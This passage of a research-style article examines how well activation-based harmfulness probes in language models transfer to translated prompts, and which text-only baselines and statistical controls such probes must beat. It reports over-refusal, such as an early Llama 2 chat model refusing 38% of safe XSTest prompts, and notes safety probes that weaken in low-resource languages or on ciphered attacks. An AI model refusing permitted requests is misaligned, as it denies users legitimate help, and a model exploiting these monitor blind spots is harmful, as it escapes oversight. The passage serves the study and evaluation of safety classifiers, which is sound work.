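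A classifier can pass a translation test by using only the length of the prompts, not their meaning. Suppose three harmful prompts have 8, 10 and 13 words, two harmless ones have 12 and 20, and the classifier scores shorter prompts as more harmful. It ranks five of the six harmful-harmless pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. If translation makes every prompt 30% longer, the order and the AUROC stay the same, so retention is 100%. Real translations lengthen some prompts more than others, but the classifier would keep most of its advantage over chance in any language.

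Topic is a subtler shortcut because it is part of a prompt's content. If all the harmful prompts were about crime and all the harmless ones about homework, a probe that detected topic rather than harmfulness would still look like an excellent harmfulness probe in every language the model handles. But it would label a homeowner's question about how burglars choose houses as harmful.

### Easy and hard negatives

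Balani and Panda designed their experiment to expose such shortcuts. They compared two kinds of harmless prompts, "easy negatives", which clearly differ from the harmful prompts, and "hard negatives", which resemble them. In the easy condition, the probe had to separate 200 harmful AdvBench prompts from 250 everyday Alpaca instructions.

The hard condition used *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as the question about killing a Python process mentioned earlier. Small edits, such as replacing the process with a person, turn them into 200 clearly unsafe prompts. Every prompt is a one-sentence question, so a probe can't succeed by distinguishing commands from questions. Prompt length also helps little. A classifier that ranked shorter prompts as more harmful had an AUROC of 0.534 in the hard condition,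 compared with 0.688 in the easy one.

For each condition, Balani and Panda chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out English prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, that was layer 13 for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard ones. In Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model with 32 layers, it was layer 3 for easy negatives and layer 20 for hard ones. The table shows the AUROC in each language and the chrF overlap between the XSTest prompts and their round-trip translations. chrF compares short character sequences and ranges from 0 to 100.

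| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard | Round-trip overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 100 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 76.6 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 62.4 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 67.6 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 67.7 |
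| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 72.0 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 68.6 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 | 61.9 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 | 55.5 |

With easy negatives, the Qwen probe worked almost perfectly in all nine target languages. With hard negatives, its score fell by an average of 0.017 in French, Spanish and Mandarin, 0.042 in Vietnamese, Arabic and Hindi, and 0.276 in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic, from 0.496 to 0.601, includes chance. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues had blamed the step from representation to refusal, but Balani and Panda argue that the representation looked intact in that study only because the harmless prompts were easy negatives.

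In French, one of the other six languages, the probe reached 0.99 on XSTest, which it could not have done by relying on length or on the form of a command. Some superficial cues do survive translation. XSTest's safe prompts include questions about building a weapon in Minecraft and about James Bond's social security number, and translators normally leave such names unchanged. A probe could learn to treat a request as harmless because it mentions a game or a fictional character. A word-count classifier trained on the English prompts would have shown how much such names help separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, but Balani and Panda's only text-only check was on length.

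The non-English scores may also be too high. Balani and Panda trained the probe on all 450 English prompts and then tested it on translations of those same prompts. In a logistic regression with their penalty on large weights, the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations, so the score of a translation with activation *x′* is

$$s(x') = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i \cdot x') + b$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the activation of the *i*-th English prompt, and α<sub>i</sub> is positive if that prompt is harmful and negative if it is harmless. If a translation's activation is much more similar to that of its English original than to those of the other prompts, the original's term dominates the sum, and the probe gives the translation the same label as the original. The probe would then be matching translations to individual prompts rather than detecting harm.

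Recognition of training prompts can't explain the English score, which comes from held-out prompts, but it may have raised the French score. Recognition would also help less in languages where the model aligns translations poorly, which matches the pattern in the table. Excluding each prompt's English original from the training set when scoring its translation would remove the problem.

### What the Amharic result can show

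The comparison between easy and hard negatives also changes the layer and the harmful prompts, which go from AdvBench commands to XSTest questions. Qwen's layer 23 is close to the output, and translations may be less alike there than at layer 13. A cleaner experiment would use XSTest's unsafe prompts and the same layer throughout, and change only the harmless prompts.

The paper is also inconsistent about which XSTest prompts count as harmful. It describes the 200 prompts in its harmful class as "safe requests", but XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, and the paper assigns all of them to the harmless class. The 200 must therefore be XSTest's unsafe prompts, and the mistake is probably only in the wording.

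Translation errors are a more serious worry. Balani and Panda used a small, 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. A single word often decides whether an XSTest prompt is harmful, and if the translator mistranslates "Python process", the label no longer fits the text. The overlap measure gives the deciding word no more weight than any other, so a translation can lose it and still score well.

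We can estimate how much damage this would take. Suppose the probe is perfect whenever the deciding word survives, and that a prompt without its deciding word is equally likely to look harmful or harmless. If a share *q* of the prompts lose the word, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

The translator would have to ruin 43% of the Swahili prompts to bring the AUROC down to 0.786, and 88% of the Amharic ones to bring it down to 0.561. For Swahili, 43% seems high, because Mandarin had almost the same round-trip overlap and an AUROC of 0.964. Bad translation is a more plausible explanation for Amharic, which had the lowest overlap.

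Better translations might not have helped much. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. For each language, the paper measures how far the average activation shifts from safe to harmful prompts along the English safe-to-harmful direction, as a percentage of the shift in English. At layer 16, the shift was below 10% in 11 of 12 model-language combinations, including about −1% for both Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. This suggests that part of the problem is how well the models process these languages, though a small average shift can still separate the two classes if scores within each class vary little.

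Tokenisation may be one reason for the poor grasp. Qwen's tokenizer uses about 1.1 tokens per English word for the Mandarin prompts, 5.2 for the Amharic ones and 8.2 for the Telugu ones, so the model must assemble Telugu words from many fragments. After allowing for round-trip overlap, Balani and Panda found that a language's resource level still correlated with the fall in AUROC on Qwen (0.70, *p* = 0.038). When they also allowed for tokens per word, the correlation dropped to 0.28 and was no longer significant. Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, because Hindi uses slightly more tokens per word than Amharic but its AUROC fell by only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate these influences.

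Balani and Panda didn't test whether a classifier on a multilingual text encoder's vectors could separate the same Amharic prompts. If the classifier had succeeded, we would know that the distinction survived translation and that Qwen failed to represent it, or at least failed to represent it where the English probe could detect it.

Even with perfect translations, the English probe's failure in Amharic would be only weak evidence that it reads keywords, because the model may not represent what the Amharic prompts mean. The contrast between 0.977 and 0.561 fits a model that represents the broad topic of an Amharic prompt but not the detail that makes it harmful, and the probe may be reading that detail in English.

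### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Translation replaces the words of a request and keeps its form. Wang and colleagues tested nearly the opposite change. They trained probes on the last token's activation at the last layer to separate collections of malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of the malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Finally, they had GPT-4o paraphrase these rewrites into a different sentence structure.

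All the rewrites are meant to be harmless, so accuracy on them means the share that the probe calls harmless. These are the results, in percent, for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data:

| Model | Malicious prompts from | Accuracy on original data | Rewrites called harmless | Paraphrased rewrites called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
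| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The Gemma probe flagged about three quarters of the harmless AdvBench rewrites. A probe that relied only on dangerous words should have classified most of them as harmless, so this one must have been responding largely to something the rewriting preserved, which Wang and colleagues call an "instructional pattern". Translation would preserve most of that pattern too. If the probe flags a request for bread because it has the form of an AdvBench prompt, it will probably flag the Spanish version as well. It would probably flag a Spanish version of the bomb prompt for the same reason, and a translation test would count that as a success. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with English data, so these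 claims about translation are inferences.

The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues take it to confirm that the probes depend on the form of the prompts. But the probes also tended to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless. Probes trained on a different collection of malicious prompts flagged between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench. Paraphrasing may have made the rewrites unfamiliar too. Paraphrasing the original malicious prompts in the same way would have settled this. If the probes had still flagged those prompts, the recovery would show that they can detect harmlessness once the form is gone. Otherwise, it would show only that they detect the style of their training data.

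The cue may be very shallow, because probes on the first layer, where the last token holds little information from the rest of the prompt, already had 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. This test used the original prompts rather than the rewrites, but it suggests that the probes missed a distinction the models could make.

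The same probes falsely flagged many of XSTest's safe prompts, as the section on word-count classifiers described. A probe that makes this error may still be reading its model correctly, because some models make the same mistake. Röttger and colleagues found that an early version of Llama 2's chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, and in one reply it treated a request for a can of coke as a request for drugs. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used XSTest and similar prompts in English and five other languages and reports non-trivial refusal rates for every combination of model and language, so the prompts evidently still look harmful after translation.

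### The same topic with a different request

Translation preserves topic better than any other cue, and probes seem to rely on it. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes that detect help with chemical and biological weapons during a conversation. Existing probes raised false alarms on harmless expert discussions that used the same terminology, even though earlier work had included plenty of harmless specialist text in the training data.

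He and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how these probes combine evidence. A probe scores each stretch of text, and a few very high scores can decide the result, so one passage about a pathogen may be enough. Their version averages the eight highest-scoring stretches and penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught about 36% more harmful conversations than strong existing probes. The probes also had an AUROC above 0.98 on attacks written in character-level ciphers, tested on models fine-tuned to read those ciphers. A cipher changes the surface of a text even more than translation does but keeps the topic, so passing this test, like passing a translation test, doesn't show whether a probe detects intent or only topic.

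*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) has the most careful test of topic as a cue. Language models drafted pairs of English requests, one harmful and one legitimate, that share a topic and have a similar form. For example, one request might involve adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other analysing the program after an attack. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand, and the main set has 70 pairs.

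Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, using each activation's largest value across the prompt's tokens. Schwarz set each probe's threshold low enough to catch about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench prompts, and applied the same procedure to two word-based classifiers, one counting words and word pairs and the other counting character sequences. The broad test in the table compares unseen AdvBench prompts with safe prompts from XSTest.

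| Classifier | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 69 of 70 |
| Probe on Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 69 of 70 |
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 57 of 70 |
| Probe on Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 68 of 70 |
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 48 of 70 |
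| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 | 59% | 46 of 70 |
| Character counts | 0.987 | 0.567 | 70% | 56 of 70 |

(Balani and Panda cite lower figures for the matched pairs, 0.590 to 0.690, which the current version of the paper has replaced.)

The probes usually scored the harmful request higher than its legitimate partner, yet they blocked most of the legitimate requests. This can happen if the score depends mostly on the topic and only slightly on whether the request is harmful. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests about malware score 9 and 8, and those about tax fraud score 5 and 4. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but a threshold low enough to block the harmful tax fraud request also blocks the legitimate malware request.

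The table allows a rough estimate of how much the topic contributes. Treat each score as the sum of a level that both members of a pair share, a bonus δ for harmful requests, and individual variation. If the shared level and the individual variation follow bell curves with variances σ<sub>t</sub>² and σ<sub>e</sub>², then

$$\text{share of pairs in order} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma_e^2}}\right),\qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)}}\right)$$

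where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The shared level cancels when we compare two members of the same pair, but not when we compare requests from different pairs. For the Llama probe, 0.829 and 0.701 correspond to *z* values of 0.95 and 0.53. The squared ratio of these is about 3.2, so the shared level accounts for roughly 69% of the variation among requests of the same class. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the figure is about 46%. The shared level includes the form of the request as well as its topic, and a good translator would preserve both.

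The probes still did much better than the two word-based classifiers, which were close to chance on the matched pairs. The probes were therefore detecting something beyond the vocabulary of AdvBench. Schwarz didn't train a sentence encoder on the same broad data, so we can't tell whether it could also be detected from the text without the model's activations.

The activations contained more information than these probes used. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on some of the matched pairs and tested on others reached AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.995 for the three models tested. But a word-count classifier trained in the same way reached 0.955, so the wording of the pairs still carried much information about the labels. A language model used to check the pairs agreed with 94% of the labels on individual requests but rated only 72% of the pairs as sharing the same form, so the matching was imperfect.

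Difficulty also depends on the probe. Schwarz's probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' probes blocked. The two sets of probes read different tokens and had different training data and thresholds. A set of harmless prompts that is hard for one classifier may be easy for another, which is one reason to use the same negatives for a probe and the text-only classifiers it is compared with.

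### What earlier work on translated test sets found

None of the experiments on form or topic used translated prompts, but older research on multilingual classifiers shows that shortcuts can cross languages. *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models* (Rajaee and Monz, 2024) studies the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the English training data, a sentence that shares many words with the first one usually follows from it, and classifiers learn to rely on this. The shortcut doesn't depend on English, because if two English sentences share a word, their Swahili translations will often share one too.

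To remove the overlap, Rajaee and Monz gave the two sentences in different languages. The average accuracy of a multilingual BERT classifier fell from 65.7% to 54.5%. Accuracy fell from 61.3% to 22.3% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, and rose from 67.3% to 70.5% on the others. A classifier that takes low overlap to mean "does not follow" would show this pattern. In pairs that included a Swahili sentence, the BERT classifier recognised only 8.3% of the cases where the second sentence followed. Rajaee and Monz conclude that what transfers across languages is mostly bias from the training data, especially in low-resource languages. They also allow that the classifier may instead be treating a difference in language as a difference in meaning.

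Rajaee and Monz then trained classifiers on English sentences with the words in random order. Tested on normal sentences in many languages, these classifiers averaged 63.8%, barely below the original 65.7%. Shuffling the words of the questions had a similarly small effect on question answering. On a third task, recognising paraphrases among sentences that share most of their words, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 55.4%. Readers can still recognise the topic of a shuffled sentence, such as one about bombs, so Rajaee and Monz go too far in describing the shuffled data as meaningless. But the result shows that a classifier can transfer across languages without using information about who did what to whom. A harmfulness probe that had learned only which concepts appear in a prompt could transfer in the same way.

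Translation can also add differences that have nothing to do with language. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, studied the same inference task, for which professional translators had translated the two sentences of each pair separately. A word that appeared in both sentences might therefore be translated differently in each, which lowered the overlap. A multilingual classifier trained on ordinary English labelled the second sentence as following from the first in 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the translated ones. The true figure was 33.3% in both.

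Artetxe and colleagues remedied this by training on translated text. When they machine-translated the English training data into Finnish and back, average accuracy across 15 languages rose from 81.0% to 83.2%, but accuracy showed no clear gain on a test set originally written in Spanish. In another experiment, they machine-translated the test sets into English. A classifier trained on machine-translated Finnish averaged 80.5% on these, compared with 77.9% for one trained on original English. In this experiment, the mismatch between original and translated text reduced accuracy more than the mismatch between Finnish and English.

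A probe may lose accuracy after translation partly because of the style of translated text. Style could also make a probe look better than it is. If harmful and harmless prompts are translated by different methods, for example one set by professional translators and the other by machine, a classifier trained on them could learn to tell the methods apart.

Balani and Panda could have checked for such losses by running the English probe on the round-trip translations they already had of the XSTest prompts. If the probe had separated the prompts translated back from Swahili, the deciding words must have survived in the Swahili text, and the lower score would come from how Qwen handles Swahili. If it had failed, the most likely cause would be the translator, though the words might have been lost in the translation back to English.

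## Which text-only baselines a probe must beat

Most of the experiments on translated prompts described so far included no text-only classifier trained on the same prompts, so their results can't show how much of the probe's success depended on the model's activations. Adding a single baseline won't be enough, because each baseline tests a different explanation of that success.

For some properties, researchers can avoid the problem by choosing texts whose wording doesn't reveal the property. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studies probes for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. The method compares the suspect questions with fresh ones, and it requires that the two sets be indistinguishable from their text alone. Otherwise, a classifier with no access to the model can score well just because the two sets come from different periods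 and cover different topics.

This precaution isn't possible for harmfulness, because a prompt's text is what makes it harmful. A careful reader could label nearly every prompt correctly. Text-only baselines can therefore score anywhere from chance to nearly perfect, so we can conclude little from a probe beating a baseline until we know which baseline it was.

### Seven baselines, roughly in order of strength

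| Baseline | A clear win makes it unlikely that | It could still be that |
|---|---|---|
| Length and punctuation | formatting explains the probe's score | the probe responds to particular words or to the topic |
| English TF-IDF | English vocabulary explains the score | the probe responds to individual words in any language |
| TF-IDF with machine translation | individual words explain the score, whatever the language | an encoder would extract the rest of the content just as well |
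| Frozen multilingual sentence embedding with logistic regression | this encoder makes the same content equally easy to extract | a better encoder would |
| Fine-tuned multilingual encoder or guard model | the encoder lost only because nobody had adapted it to the task | the probed model is larger and has read more text |
| Large embedding model, or another language model's activations, matched in size to the probed model | any model of that size would do as well | the probed model is a better reader of these languages |
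| Prompted language model | simply asking a capable model would work as well | the instructions were poor |

More sophisticated baselines do not always score higher. For example, after training on some of Schwarz's matched pairs, a small sentence encoder had an AUROC of 0.908 on the rest, while word counts had 0.955. A researcher should therefore run several baselines and compare the probe with the best of them.

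A baseline that uses length and punctuation takes minutes to test. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used a fuller baseline of 14 surface statistics, including sentence length and variety of vocabulary, in a study of whether models can tell human writing from AI writing. Many of these cues survive translation, so this baseline matters as much in Swahili as in English.

English TF-IDF is informative on English prompts but not on translated ones, where beating it only repeats the result of the translation test.

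Translation makes the test fair for a word-count classifier by putting the training and test prompts in the same language. The researcher can translate every test prompt into English (the translate-first baseline), or translate the English training prompts into Swahili and train the classifier on those. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared the two approaches on the task of identifying what a review expresses an opinion about, but used neural encoders instead of word counts.

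According to *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, training on translations consistently beat translating the test text, but the strongest multilingual encoder did better than either without translation. The task was to label individual words, which makes translating the test text harder than it is for whole prompts.

A probe may beat the translation baselines only because its model handles Swahili better than the translator does. For example, the translator may lose the word that makes a prompt harmful. Reading a sample of the translations would show how often this happens.

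Beating a classifier trained on frozen sentence embeddings is the first evidence that activations may have an advantage over outside encoders. The result applies only to the encoder tested, so that encoder should be strong in the test language. Fine-tuning the encoder addresses the objection that the probe won only because the encoder was never adapted to the task, but with a few hundred training prompts, fine-tuning may do worse than logistic regression on the frozen embeddings. Guard models are trained on far more labels than the probe, often with a different definition of harm, so losing to one is weak evidence that activations are harder to read than text.

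Matching the baseline's size to the probed model's removes another uninteresting explanation, that bigger models process text better. Ashuach and colleagues divide an activation into a public part, which any model could compute from the question, and a private part, such as whether this model recalled a fact. If only the public part helps predict the label, a better outside model should beat the probe. Using another chat model as the outside model complicates this test, because its private part will often agree with the probed model's.

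A prompted language model is often a weak baseline, even though it sounds like the hardest one to beat. *Translate, then Detect* found that trained toxicity classifiers generally beat prompted models, including in six of seven cases in low-resource languages when both received translated text. In *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), a prompted model scored 0.480, slightly below chance, when predicting whether irrelevant details would lower another model's confidence in the right answer to a physics problem.

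Yes-or-no answers also put a prompted model at a disadvantage. Suppose it flags 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Its AUROC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.05)/2, or 0.875. Lowering its false alarm rate to 1% requires ignoring four fifths of its flags at random, so it then catches only 16% of harmful prompts. Scoring each prompt by the probability the model gives to "yes" avoids this problem.

### Two controls inside the network

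Two further controls use the probed model itself, so they aren't text-only baselines. They test which parts of the model the probe needs.

Before the first layer, each token has a learned vector that is the same wherever the token appears. Averaging these input embeddings over a prompt gives a vector with no information about word order or context. Because related words often have similar vectors, a classifier trained on the average can recognise synonyms that TF-IDF would miss, and perhaps some foreign words. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the layers have added nothing necessary for the probe's accuracy. In Laubrock's study, averaged input embeddings did about as well as deep layers at separating human chat messages from AI ones, even though that task seems to require careful reading.

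The other control is an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture but random weights. Probes on such copies can do surprisingly well, as *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes. Random layers scramble the input embeddings without destroying them, so a probe can still detect which words a prompt contains. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three models for interpretable features and got scores of 0.76 to 0.84 from the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 from random copies. It attributes the random copies' margin above 0.50 to similarities between input embeddings.

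An untrained copy of the model is a useful control in English but a poor one after translation, because it gives "bomb" and its Amharic equivalent unrelated vectors. A probe trained on the copy's English activations should therefore score close to chance in Amharic. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) similarly warns that random models may offer a probe only low-level patterns such as word identity. A more demanding control keeps the trained input embeddings and randomises only the layers above them.

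### Rules for a fair contest

The probe and the baseline should learn from the same prompts, labels and languages. The harmless test prompts should include some that closely resemble harmful ones. If they are all easy to tell apart from harmful prompts, a word-count baseline and a probe can both score above 0.97, which leaves almost no room to measure a difference between them.

All versions of a prompt, including translations, paraphrases and matched partners, should stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise a classifier can succeed by matching translations to their originals, and this leak could favour encoders like LaBSE over the probe. Schwarz kept both members of each pair together, and Mishra and colleagues did the same with all four versions of each physics problem.

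The probe and the baseline should also get the same amount of tuning. Researchers should choose the baseline's penalty on large weights as carefully as the probe's, and use the encoder as its developers intended. Many embedding models are designed to take an instruction before the text. For several of them, *ALEE* used the instruction "represent every detail of this text to avoid matching to hard negatives". Leaving out the instruction might make the baseline weaker than it could be with the same encoder.

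Choosing which layer to probe is a form of tuning. Suppose the baseline and the probe at every layer have a true AUROC of 0.85, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so testing 29 layers might amount to about eight independent attempts. The best of eight scores about 1.4 standard errors too high on average, so the probe would seem to beat the baseline by nearly 0.03 with no real advantage.

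Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, warns of this bias when comparing the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines. A check with shuffled labels showed that margins of around one percentage point should not count as evidence. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer on separate validation prompts, which removes the bias from the test score. Ashuach and colleagues averaged over layers instead of choosing one. In a translation test, the validation prompts should be in English, because choosing the layer that works best in Swahili would use Swahili data to select a probe that is supposed to be English-only.

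The result should include a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. A paired bootstrap draws a random sample of test prompts with replacement, scores both classifiers on it, records the difference and repeats this thousands of times. Pairing helps because a prompt that is hard for one classifier is often hard for the other:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

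Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two measured scores. If both standard errors are 0.02 and ρ is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013. A gap of 0.03 then has a 95% interval from about 0.005 to 0.055. Treating the scores as independent would give an interval from about −0.025 to 0.085, which includes zero, so the researcher would miss the advantage.

An interval that includes zero doesn't establish a tie. An interval from −0.01 to 0.02 rules out any large advantage, but one from −0.10 to 0.12 means only that the test was too small. The usual bootstrap keeps the trained classifiers fixed, so it doesn't measure how much they would change with different training prompts. Braun's one significant result had a *p*-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after accounting for variation in the estimated baseline between random splits. Retraining both classifiers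 on several splits would reveal this kind of instability.

Evaluations should report TPR at 1% FPR alongside AUROC because it can separate classifiers whose AUROCs are nearly equal. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a harm direction. Their average AUROCs were 0.982 and 0.975, but at 1% FPR they caught 79.7% and 70.6% of harmful prompts. The measure needs many harmless prompts. With the 250 in XSTest, 1% FPR corresponds to two or three prompts, so one unusual prompt can move the threshold noticeably.

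### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains a harmfulness probe and five other classifiers on the same English prompts. The test set has 1,000 new harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless lookalikes, each in English and in a good Swahili translation. All the numbers here are invented:

| Classifier | AUROC, English | AUROC, Swahili | Retention | TPR at 1% FPR, Swahili | Probe's AUROC advantage in Swahili (95% interval) |
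|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.96 | 0.86 | 78% | 21% | – |
| Length and punctuation | 0.56 | 0.55 | 83% | 2% | 0.31 (0.28 to 0.34) |
| English TF-IDF | 0.91 | 0.53 | 7% | 1% | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.36) |
| Translate-first TF-IDF | 0.91 | 0.80 | 73% | 13% | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.08) |
| Averaged input embeddings | 0.89 | 0.60 | 26% | 2% | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.29) |
| Sentence embedding with logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.85 | 76% | 20% | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |

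A paper that compared the probe only with English TF-IDF would look impressive, because the probe keeps 78% of its performance and TF-IDF keeps 7%. The comparison shows that the probe doesn't just rely on English keywords, but the probe's Swahili score already shows that by itself.

The translate-first baseline explains much more of the probe's accuracy, reaching 0.80 by counting translated words. Most of the probe's margin over chance in Swahili is therefore no evidence of anything beyond the prompts' vocabulary. The remaining 0.06 suggests that the probe also responds to how the words are combined, provided the translation kept the important ones. Averaged input embeddings perform poorly, which shows that the probe depends on processing in the model's layers.

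The sentence embedding does about as well as the probe in both languages. The interval rules out an AUROC advantage for the probe of more than about 0.03, and the two are also close at a 1% false-alarm rate. The researcher may conclude from these results that the probe tracks content across the two languages, but not that harmfulness is easier to detect from the activations than from the sentence embedding.

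### What the activations add to a baseline

Two classifiers can have the same AUROC while making different mistakes. The probe and the encoder might each catch harmful requests that the other misses, and the difference between their AUROCs would not show this.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a way to find out. The researcher trains one classifier on the baseline's features *B*, such as the sentence embedding, and another on those features joined to the activations *A*. The gain is the drop in loss on held-out prompts:

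$$\text{gain}=L(B)-L(B,A),\qquad L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the classifier gives the correct label of the *i*-th held-out prompt, and *L* is in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. If harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, a classifier that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69.

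Suppose the sentence-embedding classifier in the table has a loss of 0.40 over the English and Swahili prompts together, and adding the activations lowers it by 0.09 nats, to 0.31. The geometric mean probability of the correct label rises from 0.67 to 0.73. The activations would then provide useful information that the embedding classifier lacked, despite the tie in AUROC. If the loss stayed at 0.40, the activations would be redundant for a classifier of this kind.

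A probe's gain over a text-only baseline can be positive even though activations contain no information about a prompt beyond what is in its text, because the gain measures only what the chosen kind of classifier can extract.

Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on parts of speech, using context-free word vectors as the baseline. For the top layer of ELMo, an early language model, simple subtraction gave an advantage of 0.16 bits over the baseline, while conditional probing gave 0.20. Subtraction gave the lower figure because it deducted information that the layer had lost but the word vectors already supplied.

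In practice the gain can be negative, even though the larger classifier could in theory ignore the activations, because adding 3,584 numbers per prompt makes overfitting easy with only a few hundred training examples. One remedy is to add only the probe's score for each prompt, computed by a probe that wasn't trained on that prompt. Schwarz similarly tested whether a probe's predictions added anything to text-only features.

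If adding the probed model's activations to an outside encoder's vectors lowers the loss, that doesn't show that the activations contain something specific to that model. Combining two imperfect representations often works better than using either alone, so the researcher should also test whether a second outside encoder's vectors help just as much. Suppose adding the activations lowers the loss from 0.40 to 0.31, and adding the second encoder's vectors instead lowers it to 0.32. Then only 0.01 of the 0.09 gain is left as a possible advantage of this model's activations over another encoder's vectors.

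### When the encoder is itself a language model

Someone who believes that the probe reads meaning can object to comparing it with text-only baselines at all. The *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) encoders, which have up to eight billion parameters, are built on the Qwen3 language models. If such an encoder ties with a probe on a chatbot, perhaps both the encoder and the chatbot understand the prompt, in which case the tie would not count against the probe.

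Language models seem to process the same content in similar ways. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that multilingual models represent sentences and their translations similarly, especially in the middle layers. But similar activations don't by themselves show understanding. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models resembled one another more than trained ones did, scoring 0.864 and 0.612 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, shared architecture can't explain why two systems trained on English labels both classify Swahili prompts well. Random weights give neither system a way to connect the two languages, so the explanation must be something both learned from text.

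So the objection is right that a tie doesn't show the probe is only matching keywords. But it doesn't defend the claim that activations give the probe an advantage over outside encoders, because a tie is evidence that the probed model offers little or nothing for this task beyond what another good encoder does.

How strongly a tie counts against such an advantage also depends on the baseline. A tie with an eight-billion-parameter encoder leaves open the possibility that only large language models can read these prompts well. A tie with LaBSE would be stronger evidence against the advantage, because LaBSE was trained to predict missing words and match translations, not to answer or refuse requests. If the probed model is from the Qwen family, a tie with a Qwen encoder might reflect shared training data, so the comparison should also include an encoder from another developer.

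Testing the claim that the model uses what the probe detects still requires intervening on the model, because beating every baseline in the table wouldn't establish the claim and tying with one wouldn't count against it.

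## What comparisons with text-only baselines have found

Most researchers who have compared probes with text-only classifiers have used word counts as the baseline. Only a few have used sentence embeddings. The probe usually performs better, but the margin varies greatly with the test set, the language and the encoder.

### Probes against word counts

In one of the more careful comparisons with word counts, Tsatsos used XSTest and held out one group of matching safe and unsafe questions at a time. For example, a classifier tested on questions about killing a process and killing a person had trained on neither. The best text-only classifier counted character sequences and had an AUROC of 0.728.

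Tsatsos then trained the classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a collection by other developers. The test used 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. The same kind of text-only classifier scored 0.640.

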